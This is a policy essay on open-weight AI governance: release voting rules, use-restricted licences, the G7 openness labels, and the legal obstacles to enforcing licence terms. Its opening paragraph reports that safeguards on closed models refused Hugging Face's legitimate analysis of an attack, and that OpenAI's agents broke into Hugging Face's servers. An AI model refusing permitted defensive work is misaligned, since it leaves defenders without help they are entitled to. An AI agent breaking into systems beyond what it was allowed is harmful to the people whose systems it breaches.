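The best example in favour of openness comes from Hugging Face. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026, safeguards on closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, blocked its analysis of the attack because they misclassified it as an attempted attack, according to CBS News. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, including GLM-5.2. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

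The episode is good evidence that a defender may need a model its supplier cannot filter. It is much weaker evidence for publishing frontier models, because GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier and was still useful. A facility might meet the same need by letting vetted defenders query its models without filters, if it could approve them within hours of an attack.

### The July 2026 letter and the replies

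The argument became public in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and claimed frontier-level performance in some areas. The US Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese developers to the Entity List the year before, and Scott Bessent now raised the possibility of sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

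On 24 July, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, published a letter against such restrictions (Fortune, 2026). By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations, including Google and OpenAI, had signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a prohibition, arguing that attackers will use advanced AI, that defenders need models of comparable ability, and that a few closed models would become single points of failure.

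Anthropic did not sign. In a statement Anthropic published a few days later, Amodei denied ever having wanted a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about criminals or a foreign army. He would rather keep advanced chips from China, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would have to be global, so China would need to agree to them.

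Amodei disputes the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that attackers would benefit more in biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while the defence would take years.

His critics doubt both the reasoning and the motive. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argues that distillation is learning from another model's results and that calling it theft is nonsense, especially for companies that trained on other people's books. He expects restrictions to push developers towards foreign tools. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who had already warned of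 regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but doubts that restricting access would stop sophisticated attackers.

Both camps have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones, and Microsoft and Google offer open models through their cloud services. OpenAI signed the letter while privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions on Chinese open weight models*.

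Amodei has the better case about testing, since nobody can know in advance whether attackers or defenders will gain more from a particular model. But the critics are right that a compulsory test can work as a ban if small developers can't afford it, or if nobody has said what counts as a pass.

### What the US government did next

In the United States, by contrast, President Trump ordered a voluntary programme of government reviews for advanced models in June, but the White House told developers on 4 August that it would not review open-weight ones, according to The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through safety tests*. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* describes this as a setback for Amodei. The decision is also strange, because testing matters most before a release that cannot be reversed.

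Congress has been slower. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July that would base developers' duties on what their systems can do and have independent organisations review them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that after the Democrats won both chambers in November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, was rewriting it to expand incident reporting.

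Other measures restrict the use of Chinese models but not their publication. An order made public in October barred DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. In November two House committee chairmen proposed keeping all Chinese-developed models out of federal systems and high-risk infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Their report also recommends a national programme to support American open-weight models, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. *Beyond the Binary* warns that the EU's AI Act could lead to stricter scrutiny of closed models than of equally capable open ones, and suggests that the EU's AI Office develop tests specifically for open weights.

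### How a board could decide

Most proposals for a shared facility leave the release procedure open, so a board would have to assemble one from other sources. *Beyond the Binary* recommends presenting the evidence as a safety case, a type of structured argument that AISI has worked on. The team that wants to publish a model would make a precise claim, for example that the model gives an amateur no more help with pathogens than the best open model does. The team would back the claim with tests of both models, with their refusals removed, and explain why those tests would have revealed a difference. People who had no part in building the model would then try to prove the team wrong. For an ordinary paper, the reviewers should instead have to give a reason for holding it back.

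The voting rule should get stricter as a release gets harder to reverse. Suppose that ten members vote independently on a dangerous model, and each has a 30% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. Six or more will approve it 4.7% of the time, but eight or more will do so only 0.16% of the time. If the model is safe and each member has an 80% chance of recognizing that, it will be released 97% of the time when six votes are required, 68% when eight are required, and only 11% when the vote must be unanimous. A simple majority might therefore be enough for query access, two-thirds for giving weights to vetted users, and eight votes out of ten for publication.

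Real members would not judge independently, because they would all read the same test results. If the tests missed a danger, all ten members could easily miss it too, so good evidence matters more than the exact number of votes. Members would also have commercial interests, much like the companies in the July dispute. A state with its own AI developer would lose sales to a free model, while a state without a developer would welcome the model. One remedy is to require approval from a panel of scientists before the states vote. The states could still refuse a model that the panel had approved, but they could not publish one that it had rejected.

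Access could widen in stages. Vetted researchers and defenders could query the model first, followed by the public. Vetted users could then receive the weights, and finally the weights could be published. The board would review evidence of misuse before each step. The director should have the power to suspend query access immediately and explain the decision to the board afterwards, since a mistaken suspension delays users by a few days. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that American companies release open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent evaluation, in return for some protection from antitrust law. A schedule would help users plan, as long as the board could postpone a release if the model failed its evaluation.

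AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as preparation time for defenders, which suggests a waiting period of about the same length. For a model with strong cyber skills, six months would be a reasonable starting point. The wait should begin when defenders get access to the model, because they can't use it to prepare before then. The board could shorten the wait if another developer published an equally capable model, or extend it if important repairs were unfinished.

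After six months, though, the model might be little better than those anyone could already download. The Manhattan Institute concedes that the range of models both strong enough to be useful and safe enough to publish may be narrow. Some members would still value an older model whose training they had supervised and which neither Washington nor Beijing could switch off.

When reviewers refuse to release a researcher's paper, they should give their reasons in writing, and people who took no part in the refusal should decide any appeal within, say, 30 days. The US directive against Anthropic gave no specific reasons, and in August five Democratic senators warned against "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models. If a state votes against publishing a model's weights and loses, its appeal should pause the release until the panel has heard it, because published weights can't be recalled.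 The rules could limit each member to one appeal per model and require new evidence, so that no government can block a model forever. Appeals over query access don't need a pause, since the facility can open the service and close it again if the objection succeeds.

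## How licences restrict the use of open-weight models

A board that votes to publish a model's weights must also decide the terms on which others may use them. Some developers require only that users keep the copyright notices. Others list forbidden uses and require anyone who redistributes the model to include the same list.

### The parts of a licence

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) describes a licence as a contract in which the owner of intellectual property lets another person use it, often within limits of place, time or purpose. Lawyers disagree about whether anyone owns model weights as intellectual property, but developers still write licences for them.

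OpenMDW-1.1 is a short licence with most of the usual parts. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, released it in May 2026 for AI models and the data, code and documents that come with them. *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026) gives the full text. The grant lets people "deal in the Model Materials without restriction" under any copyright, patent, database or trade-secret right. Anyone who passes the model on must include the licence and the notices that came with it. The termination clause takes these rights away from a user who sues anyone claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright, unless the other side sued first. Another clause lets users do anything with the model's outputs, so the licence allows a competitor to train its own model on them. In the disclaimer, the publisher promises nothing about accuracy and accepts no liability, so a hospital relies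 on the model's advice at its own risk.

A Responsible AI License (RAIL) adds use restrictions and a flow-down clause, which obliges anyone who passes the model on to impose the same restrictions on the next user. If a law firm retrains the model on contracts and a start-up builds an app on the firm's version, the restrictions still apply to the start-up, even though it has never dealt with the original developer. A user who violates the restrictions normally loses permission to use the model.

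An OpenRAIL licence lists prohibited uses and allows any other use, modification or distribution of the model, as long as anyone who passes the model on includes the list (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024, *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*). Other RAIL licences add further limits, such as allowing only research use.

### What a ban on harassment leaves open

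The research collaboration BigScience released BLOOM, a multilingual language model, in 2022 under a RAIL licence that forbids people to use the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Meta's policy for Llama 2 and 3 forbids users to "engage in, promote, incite, or facilitate the harassment, abuse, threatening, or bullying" of people. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) quote both restrictions in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*.

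If a user asks BLOOM for a rude song about the mayor, the result may well break the model's licence, because the song disparages her and the clause makes no exception for satire or public figures. The same request to Llama probably doesn't break Meta's terms, unless the song is part of a campaign of abuse. But Meta's clause also makes it a breach to "facilitate" bullying. A company that runs a chat service on Llama could be said to facilitate bullying by a customer it has never heard of, and the clause leaves open whether the company had to know.

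Many licences also forbid any use that breaks a national, local or international law, without specifying which jurisdiction's law applies. For example, an article criticising a king can be legal in its author's country but a crime in some of its readers' countries. These clauses mostly forbid uses that were already illegal, though they may give the developer, as well as the state, a reason to object.

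Licence clauses can be more precise when their subject is narrow. One type bans medical advice from a system without accreditation, except for supervised internal research and work that a medical professional oversees. A doctor can probably tell whether such a clause allows her use. An equally precise clause for dual-use work, such as finding software flaws, would be much harder to write.

Some licence conditions have little to do with preventing harm. Llama 2's licence sets extra requirements above 700 million monthly users, which only the largest internet companies have. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which covers its coding model Devstral 2, gives no rights to companies with global revenue above $20 million a month, or to their employees. The revenue limit would not exclude a criminal group that earns less. A facility's board should therefore check which users and uses a "restricted"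 licence limits.

### From a proposal to BLOOM

Contractor and colleagues first circulated their proposal for behavioural-use licensing in 2020, although McDuff and colleagues trace the idea back to 2018. By 2020, companies and institutes had published dozens of unenforceable ethical guidelines for AI, and legislation was slow. To reduce the risk of misuse, OpenAI had at first released only a much smaller version of its language model GPT-2. Contractor and colleagues wanted an option between withholding a model and releasing it without conditions. They reasoned that a licence could prohibit uses such as mass surveillance or fake news, since software licences already limited some programs to internal use or to certain countries.

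BLOOM was released in 2022 under a licence that forbids, among other things, using the model to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Hundreds of researchers from many countries developed it on a French public supercomputer, so it is about the closest precedent for a model that a shared facility might publish. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, came out under a similar licence soon afterwards.

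The licences then spread quickly. On Hugging Face, McDuff and colleagues found 209 repositories (the folders in which people publish models) under RAIL licences in September 2022, 4,035 in January 2023 and 41,700 in January 2024. Those 41,700 made up 24% of all the repositories that had a licence. Only the Apache licence, an ordinary open-source one, was more common. But RAIL licences ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and the Creative Commons licences.

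The licence choices of a few well-known developers could account for most of this growth, because anyone who publishes an altered copy of a model under these terms has to keep its restrictions. Image generators were the most common kind of model under these terms, largely because of Stable Diffusion. The figure of 41,700 therefore does not represent that many separate decisions in favour of responsible use.

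### Counting 1.7 million repositories

McDuff and colleagues repeated the count in May 2025. They checked 1,704,180 repositories on Hugging Face for licence labels and found them on almost 650,000. They treated any licence with behavioural-use clauses as a RAIL licence, whatever its name, and counted the MIT, Apache, BSD and GPL families as open source. RAIL licences accounted for 12.1% and open-source licences for 61.5%.

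These percentages must refer to the repositories with a licence, since 61.5% of 1.7 million would be over a million. About 79,000 repositories therefore had use restrictions and 400,000 had open-source terms. The remaining 26% had other licences, which may include some custom terms that restrict use. The survey also counts a slightly altered copy of a model the same as the original.

McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as increasing, which is true of the number of repositories, but the share of licensed repositories whose licences restrict use has fallen by about half. Counting the 3,566 repositories under the Llama 2 licence, which also restricts use, there were about 45,000 such repositories in January 2024, or 26% of those with a licence. By May 2025 that number had grown by roughly three-quarters, while the number of licensed repositories had almost quadrupled. The categories in the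 two surveys may not match exactly, but this is unlikely to explain such a large drop. One likely cause is that developers were building more on models with open-source licences, such as Alibaba's Qwen family.

Contractor and McDuff helped write the original proposal and both surveys, and both belong to the initiative that promotes RAIL licences, so they have a stake in the licences' success. Their figures seem careful enough, but their description of the trend calls for more caution.

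### How far the clauses agree

For the 2024 paper, McDuff and colleagues also sorted 77 clauses from seven licences and found 22 kinds of restriction. Nearly all the licences dealt with discrimination, disinformation and illegal use, and most with privacy. Only some restricted medical or military uses. A facility whose members want to rule out military use could not assume that a standard licence prohibits it.

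In 2025, researchers compared the wording of several licences by counting the pairs of neighbouring words that two licences share. Some licences were almost identical, and most shared at least 10% of their pairs with at least one other licence. This method measures copying better than it measures agreement. The BigScience and Llama clauses on harassment forbid much the same conduct but share no pair of neighbouring words.

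Small differences in wording between licences matter because developers often combine and retrain one another's models. A team that merges two models with different lists of banned uses can usually comply with both licences by following the stricter rule on each point. But the combined terms get harder to read with each merger, and users must follow bans that nobody chose for that model.

Some licence terms cannot be combined. The GPL, an open-source licence, forbids anyone who distributes a modified program from adding further restrictions, while a RAIL licence requires them to add some. A developer who combines material under both may have no lawful way to publish the result. Data licences can cause similar problems. The Allen Institute for AI first published its Dolma dataset with use restrictions, then switched to a licence without them. This allowed it to release the OLMo models, which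 were trained on that data, under the Apache licence. A shared facility would benefit from settling such questions before its members contribute models or data.

McDuff and colleagues propose "standardized customization", in which developers choose from a fixed set of clauses. Their website for creating these licences has ten compulsory clauses and fifteen optional ones. Developers can make 32,768 different selections, but the wording of each clause is fixed, so a user can compare two licences by looking at which clauses the developers chose. People created 308 licences with the website in fourteen months, not counting obvious tests, for projects as varied as salmon monitoring and self-driving cars. About half of the licences use a different selection of clauses from the default.

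This would solve the problem of wording, but it would not clarify vague clauses or make a RAIL licence compatible with the GPL. It also depends on large developers giving up licences that their own lawyers wrote, and 308 licences are very few compared with the 79,000 repositories already using other people's terms.

### Whether a restricted model can be open source

The Open Source Initiative maintains the definition of open source that most of the software industry uses. The definition's sixth rule forbids licences from discriminating against fields of endeavour, and its examples are business and genetic research. The first of the free-software movement's four freedoms is the freedom to run a program for any purpose. A model whose licence forbids medical advice or military use meets neither standard.

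The objection is partly practical. Programmers can build on thousands of open-source components because they don't need to check which uses each author prohibits. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, says in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that unfamiliar and badly drafted restrictions create "a degree of legal risk" that a real open-source licence avoids. This risk mostly deters careful users, since a company with a legal department may avoid a model that a fraudster would download without reading the terms.

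Defenders of use restrictions reply that a general-purpose model is unlike most software. The same model can write fiction or fake news, and its developers cannot foresee every use. The developers may also know about weaknesses that a general law could not cover. The 2024 paper gives the example of a translation system that makes too many mistakes to be safe for medical records, though it is fine for tourists. Its developer can restrict medical use in the licence on the day of release, while a legislature would need years to pass a rule and could hardly write one for each model.

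The four developers whom McDuff and colleagues interviewed had felt torn between sharing their work and worrying about what people would do with it. All four had chosen a use-restricted licence, so the interviews provide little evidence about developers who decided against one. PEReN, a French government office that advises on digital regulation, also wants models to be very open but prefers a licence that prohibits unethical use.

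The Open Source Initiative is right about the name, and supporters of RAIL licences mostly accept this by using a different one. The translation example is a good argument for warning users. A licence is one way to warn them, but a prominent notice beside the download might work nearly as well. The argument for a binding restriction is stronger when the user already knows about the danger and intends to go ahead, though it then depends on whether anyone can make that user stop.

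### Four labels from the G7

The G7's digital ministers tried to clear up the vocabulary in Paris on 29 May 2026. The text they approved, *Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language*, came out of a three-month partnership with the Open Source Initiative. It binds nobody. The G7 (2026) labels, from most to least open, are:

- Open Source AI with Open Data: the weights, the code for running and training the model, and all the training data, under an open-source licence
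- Open Source AI: the same, except that a detailed description may replace data that the developer cannot share
- Open Weights AI: the weights and the code for running the model, under an open-source licence
- Weights Available AI: the weights and the code for running the model, under a licence that restricts use

Unlike the usual term "open-weight model", "Open Weights AI" leaves out models with use restrictions, so Llama 2 counts only as Weights Available AI.

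The labels help a buyer see quickly whether a model comes with conditions. They are less useful for judging safety, because the same label applies whether a licence bans building weapons, customers in certain countries or rich companies. The ministers call openness a spectrum, but on their scale the licence outweighs everything else a developer shares. A facility that published all its data and code but forbade a single harmful use would drop to the lowest of the four labels.

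### The move to simpler terms

Several developers have dropped use restrictions since 2024. The table tracks the licences of some well-known models and gives the G7 label that each licence permits. A developer that uses an open-source licence could claim a higher label if it also published its training code and data.

| Model | Released | Licence | Limits on use | G7 label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
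| BLOOM | 2022 | BigScience RAIL | Forbidden uses | Weights Available |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | Meta's own | Forbidden uses; extra terms above 700 million monthly users | Weights Available |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2024 | DeepSeek's own | Forbidden uses | Weights Available |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | MIT | None | Open Weights |
| Devstral 2 | 2025 | Mistral's modified MIT | No companies with revenue above $20 million a month | Weights Available |
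| Mistral Large 3 | 2025 | Apache 2.0 | None | Open Weights |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 2026 | OpenMDW-1.1 | None | Open Weights, if OpenMDW counts as open source |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | 2026 | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence | Open Weights |

Licence terms can vary between models from the same developer. In October 2025, Mistral AI's *Model weights* listed three licences for different models, including one for research and another that excluded commercial production. Mistral then released Large 3 under Apache 2.0 (*Introducing Mistral 3*, 2025). Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, switched from a use-restricted licence to an open-source one and then back to a use-restricted one.

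Meta's change is the most striking, because Llama did so much to spread use restrictions. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a good home computer, under the Apache licence. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, a developer's blog post, Willison (2026) welcomed this "clean" licence after the "janky" Llama ones. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) reports that Amanda Brock, who heads the British open-technology group OpenUK, also praised the absence of commercial restrictions but pointed out that Meta had withheld the training data and code.

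Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the download page for one version of the model, still mentions a usage policy and advises users to add safeguards. It lists illegal uses, and any others the Apache licence prohibits, as out of scope. But the Apache licence has no list of forbidden uses, so most of this is probably advice and not a condition of the licence. People who use the same model on Nvidia's servers face more terms, because NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* page adds a trial-service agreement and Nvidia's own model licence to the Apache licence.

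Competition probably explains much of the change, since Chinese rivals had been winning developers over from Meta. The choice of model also matters, because a developer that publishes only models it considers fairly safe has less need of a list of forbidden uses. Meta tested Muse Glimmer itself, rated its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower, and found it weaker than larger open-weight models on most of the relevant tests. Models near the frontier are a harder case, because a list might look more necessary but the people it is aimed at would also have more reason to ignore it.

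### The argument over OpenMDW

Older open-source licences cover software and may not clearly grant rights in weights or data. Academics who wanted to publish a model properly told the Linux Foundation that they found it confusing to choose a separate licence for each part. The foundation developed the first version of the OpenMDW licence in 2025 with Amazon, Meta, IBM and Microsoft, partly to replace licences that excluded particular users or uses (Linux Foundation, *Why We Built the OpenMDW License*, 2025). When the Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 on 28 May, Nvidia said it would use this version for future models in four of its families. By August, Nvidia had put it on 19 models, and the American developers Arcee AI and Poolside had also adopted it.

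The only substantive change in version 1.1 of the OpenMDW licence is that users now lose their rights if they sue over copyright, as well as if they sue over patents. For example, a newspaper might use an OpenMDW model to translate its articles and then find that the model can reproduce them. If it sued the developer for copyright infringement, it would have to stop using the model. The Apache licence has a similar clause, but only for patent claims.

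Dolan, a senior lawyer at the Linux Foundation, submitted version 1.1 of the licence to the Open Source Initiative for approval on 13 August. He affirmed that it does not discriminate against any field of endeavour. The debate that followed was mostly about the termination clause. Pamela Chestek, an American lawyer, warned that the clause could leave a user "high and dry", possibly without a business, and said she would not call the licence acceptable open source (Chestek, in *For Approval*). Dolan replied that the Initiative had approved a licence with a comparable clause before. He also argued that the Initiative's definition of open source contains no rule about what may end a licence (quoted by Fontana, 2026, in *For Approval*).

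Dolan seems to be right about the text of the definition, but Chestek's worry is fair for anyone who builds a business on a single model. The reviewers were still arguing on 28 August. A licence for AI has to satisfy two definitions, the original one for software and a newer one for AI. This licence drew objections even though it is very permissive and forbids no uses.

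## Enforcing licence terms after the weights are downloaded

Suppose a facility publishes a model under a licence that forbids harassment, and a small company abroad uses a retrained copy to send thousands of threatening messages to a journalist. To enforce the licence, the facility has to notice the messages, trace them to its model and find out who was running it. It then needs a legal claim, a court with power over the company, and an effective remedy, such as damages the company can afford or an order it can't ignore. If any step fails, the company can keep violating the licence.

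### The odds of paying a penalty

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can often enforce its terms without going to court, by banning users' accounts. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, give the example of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president. OpenAI banned the account of the chatbot's developer. This doesn't work against people who have downloaded a model's weights, because they don't need an account to run it.

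As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 30% chance that anyone notices the misuse, a 50% chance that they can then trace it to the model, a 50% chance that they can then identify the user, and a 30% chance that all three legal steps then succeed. The chance that the user pays is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.0225, or about 2%. With a penalty of $10 million, the expected cost of misuse is $225,000, so the licence deters a calculating user only if the misuse would earn less than that.

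A bigger penalty helps less than it seems to. At the same odds, deterring someone who expects to gain $5 million would take a penalty of about $222 million, which few small companies could pay. A user with only $50,000 to lose faces an expected cost of about $1,100, however large the penalty is. Someone who harasses an enemy out of spite may not weigh the odds at all. A licence probably deters careful, wealthy companies most, and they are also the least likely to send the threats.

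### Whether anyone owns the weights

The legal claim depends heavily on whether copyright protects model weights. Copyright binds everybody, but if nobody owns the weights, a licence is at most a contract, which binds only those who agreed to it.

Henderson and Lemley think American copyright law probably doesn't protect weights, for two reasons. First, the law requires a human author, and although developers choose the data and the training method, an algorithm sets each weight. The US Copyright Office compares a person who prompts an image generator to someone giving instructions to a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley see training in much the same way. Second, the law excludes procedures and methods of operation, and a set of weights is arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

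The best argument that copyright protects model weights is an analogy with ordinary software. Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't read it. Someone who downloads a model also copies the entire file, not just some useful function of it. Henderson and Lemley reply that weights, unlike object code, are not a translation of something a programmer wrote. That seems right for a model trained mainly on text scraped from the internet, but less obviously so for one whose developers wrote or picked thousands of training examples by hand. Those developers would still have to show that the weights contain their choices in some recognisable form.

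A developer could instead claim copyright in its selection of training data. American law protects a creative selection even if the items in it belong to other people. But taking everything available on the internet is hardly creative, and a model does not reproduce its training data in the way a published anthology reproduces poems. The small program that runs the model probably has copyright protection, but users can run the weights with a different program.

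European law starts from a similar test, whether the work is its author's own intellectual creation, and the same doubts arise. The EU also has a database right, which rewards investment instead of creativity. It lets someone who has spent heavily on gathering, checking or presenting a database's contents stop others from extracting a substantial part of them. A developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, but the right covers only collections of independent items that a user can look up individually, and a single weight means nothing on its own. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice also held that money spent creating data, as opposed to collecting it, does not count towards the required investment. Only makers based in the EU can hold the right, so a facility there could at least try the argument, but one near Geneva could not.

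*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds no settled precedent on the matter and considers protection unlikely. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports that the open-source community has not agreed on whether ordinary licence mechanisms can govern weights at all.

### What the Getty and GEMA rulings decided

Two European courts ruled in November 2025 on whether weights can contain copies of other people's works. In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. The High Court found that the model was not an infringing copy because its weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). The judge reasoned that copying photographs while making a model was not enough to make the model an infringing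 copy (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*). Getty had dropped its main claim, about the training itself, for jurisdictional reasons. Getty received permission to appeal on 16 December 2025 (Shepherd and Wedderburn, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

A week after the London judgment, a regional court in Munich reached a different result in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case brought by the society that collects royalties for German songwriters. The court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs, and that storing the lyrics in the weights counted as reproducing them. The facts differed from those in the London case because the Munich court could see that the models output the lyrics almost word for word.

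Neither court decided who owns the weights, but the rulings are relevant to an unusual workaround that Henderson and Lemley consider. A developer could make its model memorise a text the developer wrote, so that anyone who copies the model also copies the text. This might work under the Munich court's reasoning. But a user could retrain the model to forget the text, and the argument is awkward for any company that is telling other courts that its models do not store their training data. Henderson and Lemley doubt that a company would make that argument.

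### Conditions and promises

Even if copyright does protect weights, it may not help with the clauses that matter most. Two American cases explain why.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) concerned free software for controlling model trains. Robert Jacobsen's licence let anyone copy and change the files if they kept the authors' names and described their changes. Matthew Katzer's company put some of the files in a commercial product without doing either. The trial court treated these terms as promises, so Jacobsen could sue only for breach of contract, but the appeals court treated them as conditions on the permission to copy. Katzer had not met them, so he might have copied without permission, and Jacobsen could sue for copyright infringement. That made it easier to ask for a court order to stop the copying, and Jacobsen did not have to prove that he had lost money on software he gave away.

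*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) set a limit on this. MDY sold a bot that played the early levels of the online game World of Warcraft for people who found them dull. Blizzard, which made the game, forbade bots in its terms of use, and argued that players who used one were infringing its copyright. The appeals court disagreed. Breaking a licence term is copyright infringement only if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as the rights to copy, adapt or distribute the work. A ban on bots concerns how people play. The court feared that a software owner could otherwise turn any conduct it disliked into infringement. (MDY still lost on a separate claim about evading Blizzard's bot detection.)

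The flow-down clause in a RAIL licence, which requires distributors to pass along the list of forbidden uses, is a condition on distributing the model, much like the terms in Jacobsen. A ban on harassment looks more like Blizzard's ban on bots. So copyright might support the duty to pass the list along but do little to stop the forbidden uses themselves.

The facility's lawyer could reply that the licence ends when someone breaks it, and that running the model copies the weights into the computer's memory. Every run after the first breach would then be unlicensed copying. It is hard to predict whether an American court would accept this argument after *MDY*, and the court would also have to find that copyright covers the weights.

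### Suing someone who never agreed

A contract covering the weights can be valid even if nobody owns them. Under American law, a person who clicks "I accept" before downloading a model has usually made a contract, and Meta and Stability AI have asked for that click on their official download pages. But the company that threatened the journalist may have got its copy from someone else's page, which showed no terms. Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing. The facility might sue whoever removed the terms, if it can find them, but that person may be a student who has no money and has not threatened anyone.

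A contract claim can also fail because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are in substance copyright claims. This doctrine is called preemption, and American courts disagree about how far it goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a court in Chicago enforced a licence that forbade commercial use of a telephone directory on disc, although copyright does not protect the facts in a directory. In 2022 a New York court rejected a claim by Genius, a song lyrics website, that Google had broken its terms by copying transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court thought it was trying to use a contract to control copying. A Californian judge took a similar view in 2024 when the social network X sued Bright Data, which had collected public posts from X.

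Henderson and Lemley argue that bans on harmful use have a better chance of being enforced than bans on competition, because they protect something other than control over copying, such as privacy or public safety. That is encouraging for a facility, which would care mainly about harmful use, but the remedy would still be a problem. Damages for breach of contract normally compensate the person who made the contract for their own loss. The journalist suffered most of the harm but has no contract with anyone, and the facility would struggle to show that the threats had cost it a particular sum.

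Other American laws give licensors little help. The US Supreme Court held in 2021 that a person does not break the main anti-hacking statute merely by misusing information they were allowed to access, and anyone is allowed to access a published model. Trade secret law can't protect a file that anyone may download. The Copyright Office takes the view that bypassing a model's safeguards does not break the law against circumventing access controls on copyrighted works.

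### A model for the Chinese army

As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues still described such clauses as untested in court. Developers had had good opportunities to enforce them, such as when people openly used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real women without their consent, which the model's licence prohibited.

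The best-known breach involved Meta's Llama. On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some at institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model into a military tool called ChatBIT. They trained it on about 100,000 military dialogues to gather intelligence and answer questions. A Meta executive told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke the company's policy. Meta also said that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so much in AI.

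Three days later Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, making an exception to the same policy. It did not announce any legal action against the researchers.

The breach was easy to notice, and the model and its users were easy to identify, because the researchers had published a paper under their own names that said which model they had used. The obstacles to enforcement were legal. Copies of the first Llama had been circulating since a leak in 2023, so the researchers may never have accepted Meta's terms. Even if they had, an American judgment would have very little effect on a Chinese military academy. Meta may have been right that the model was outdated, in which case the breach did limited harm, but a licence would be just as hard to enforce against the same people if they used a much stronger model.

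Developers have another reason not to sue. Many of them trained their models on data from websites whose terms forbade it. If they persuade judges to enforce online terms strictly, those websites can use the rulings against them. Henderson and Lemley suspect that this makes companies reluctant to sue, even over harmful use.

### How restrictions get lost

A user who wants to obey the licence may never see it. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, call the loss of licence terms as models are reused "license drift". They collected the licence labels of 1.6 million models on Hugging Face and chose the 9,112 with more than 20 likes. They then searched GitHub for programs that used those models, and kept only the programs whose code ran a model rather than just mentioning it in a comment. This left about 136,000 projects, whose licence files they scanned.

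Of the 362,424 links between a model and a project, 35.5% broke the model's licence under the study's test. In most of these cases the model had an AI licence with use restrictions and the project had an ordinary permissive licence such as MIT. Only 0.4% of projects that used a model with an AI licence had such a licence themselves.

The 35.5% figure depends on which table of compatible licences is used. Jewitt and colleagues added AI licences to an existing table. When they applied the European Commission's table to the same links, they found conflicts in only 3.2%. A table from an earlier study gave 1.1%. As they point out, those tables miss the special duties in AI licences. But many of the projects probably contain no weights, only a few lines of code that fetch the model from Hugging Face, where its licence still applies. A programmer who puts an MIT licence on that code has not necessarily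 given anyone new rights in the model. The study also relies on the labels that people chose when uploading, some of which will be wrong. Its figures are therefore better evidence of how rarely the next user is shown the restrictions than of how often people break the law.

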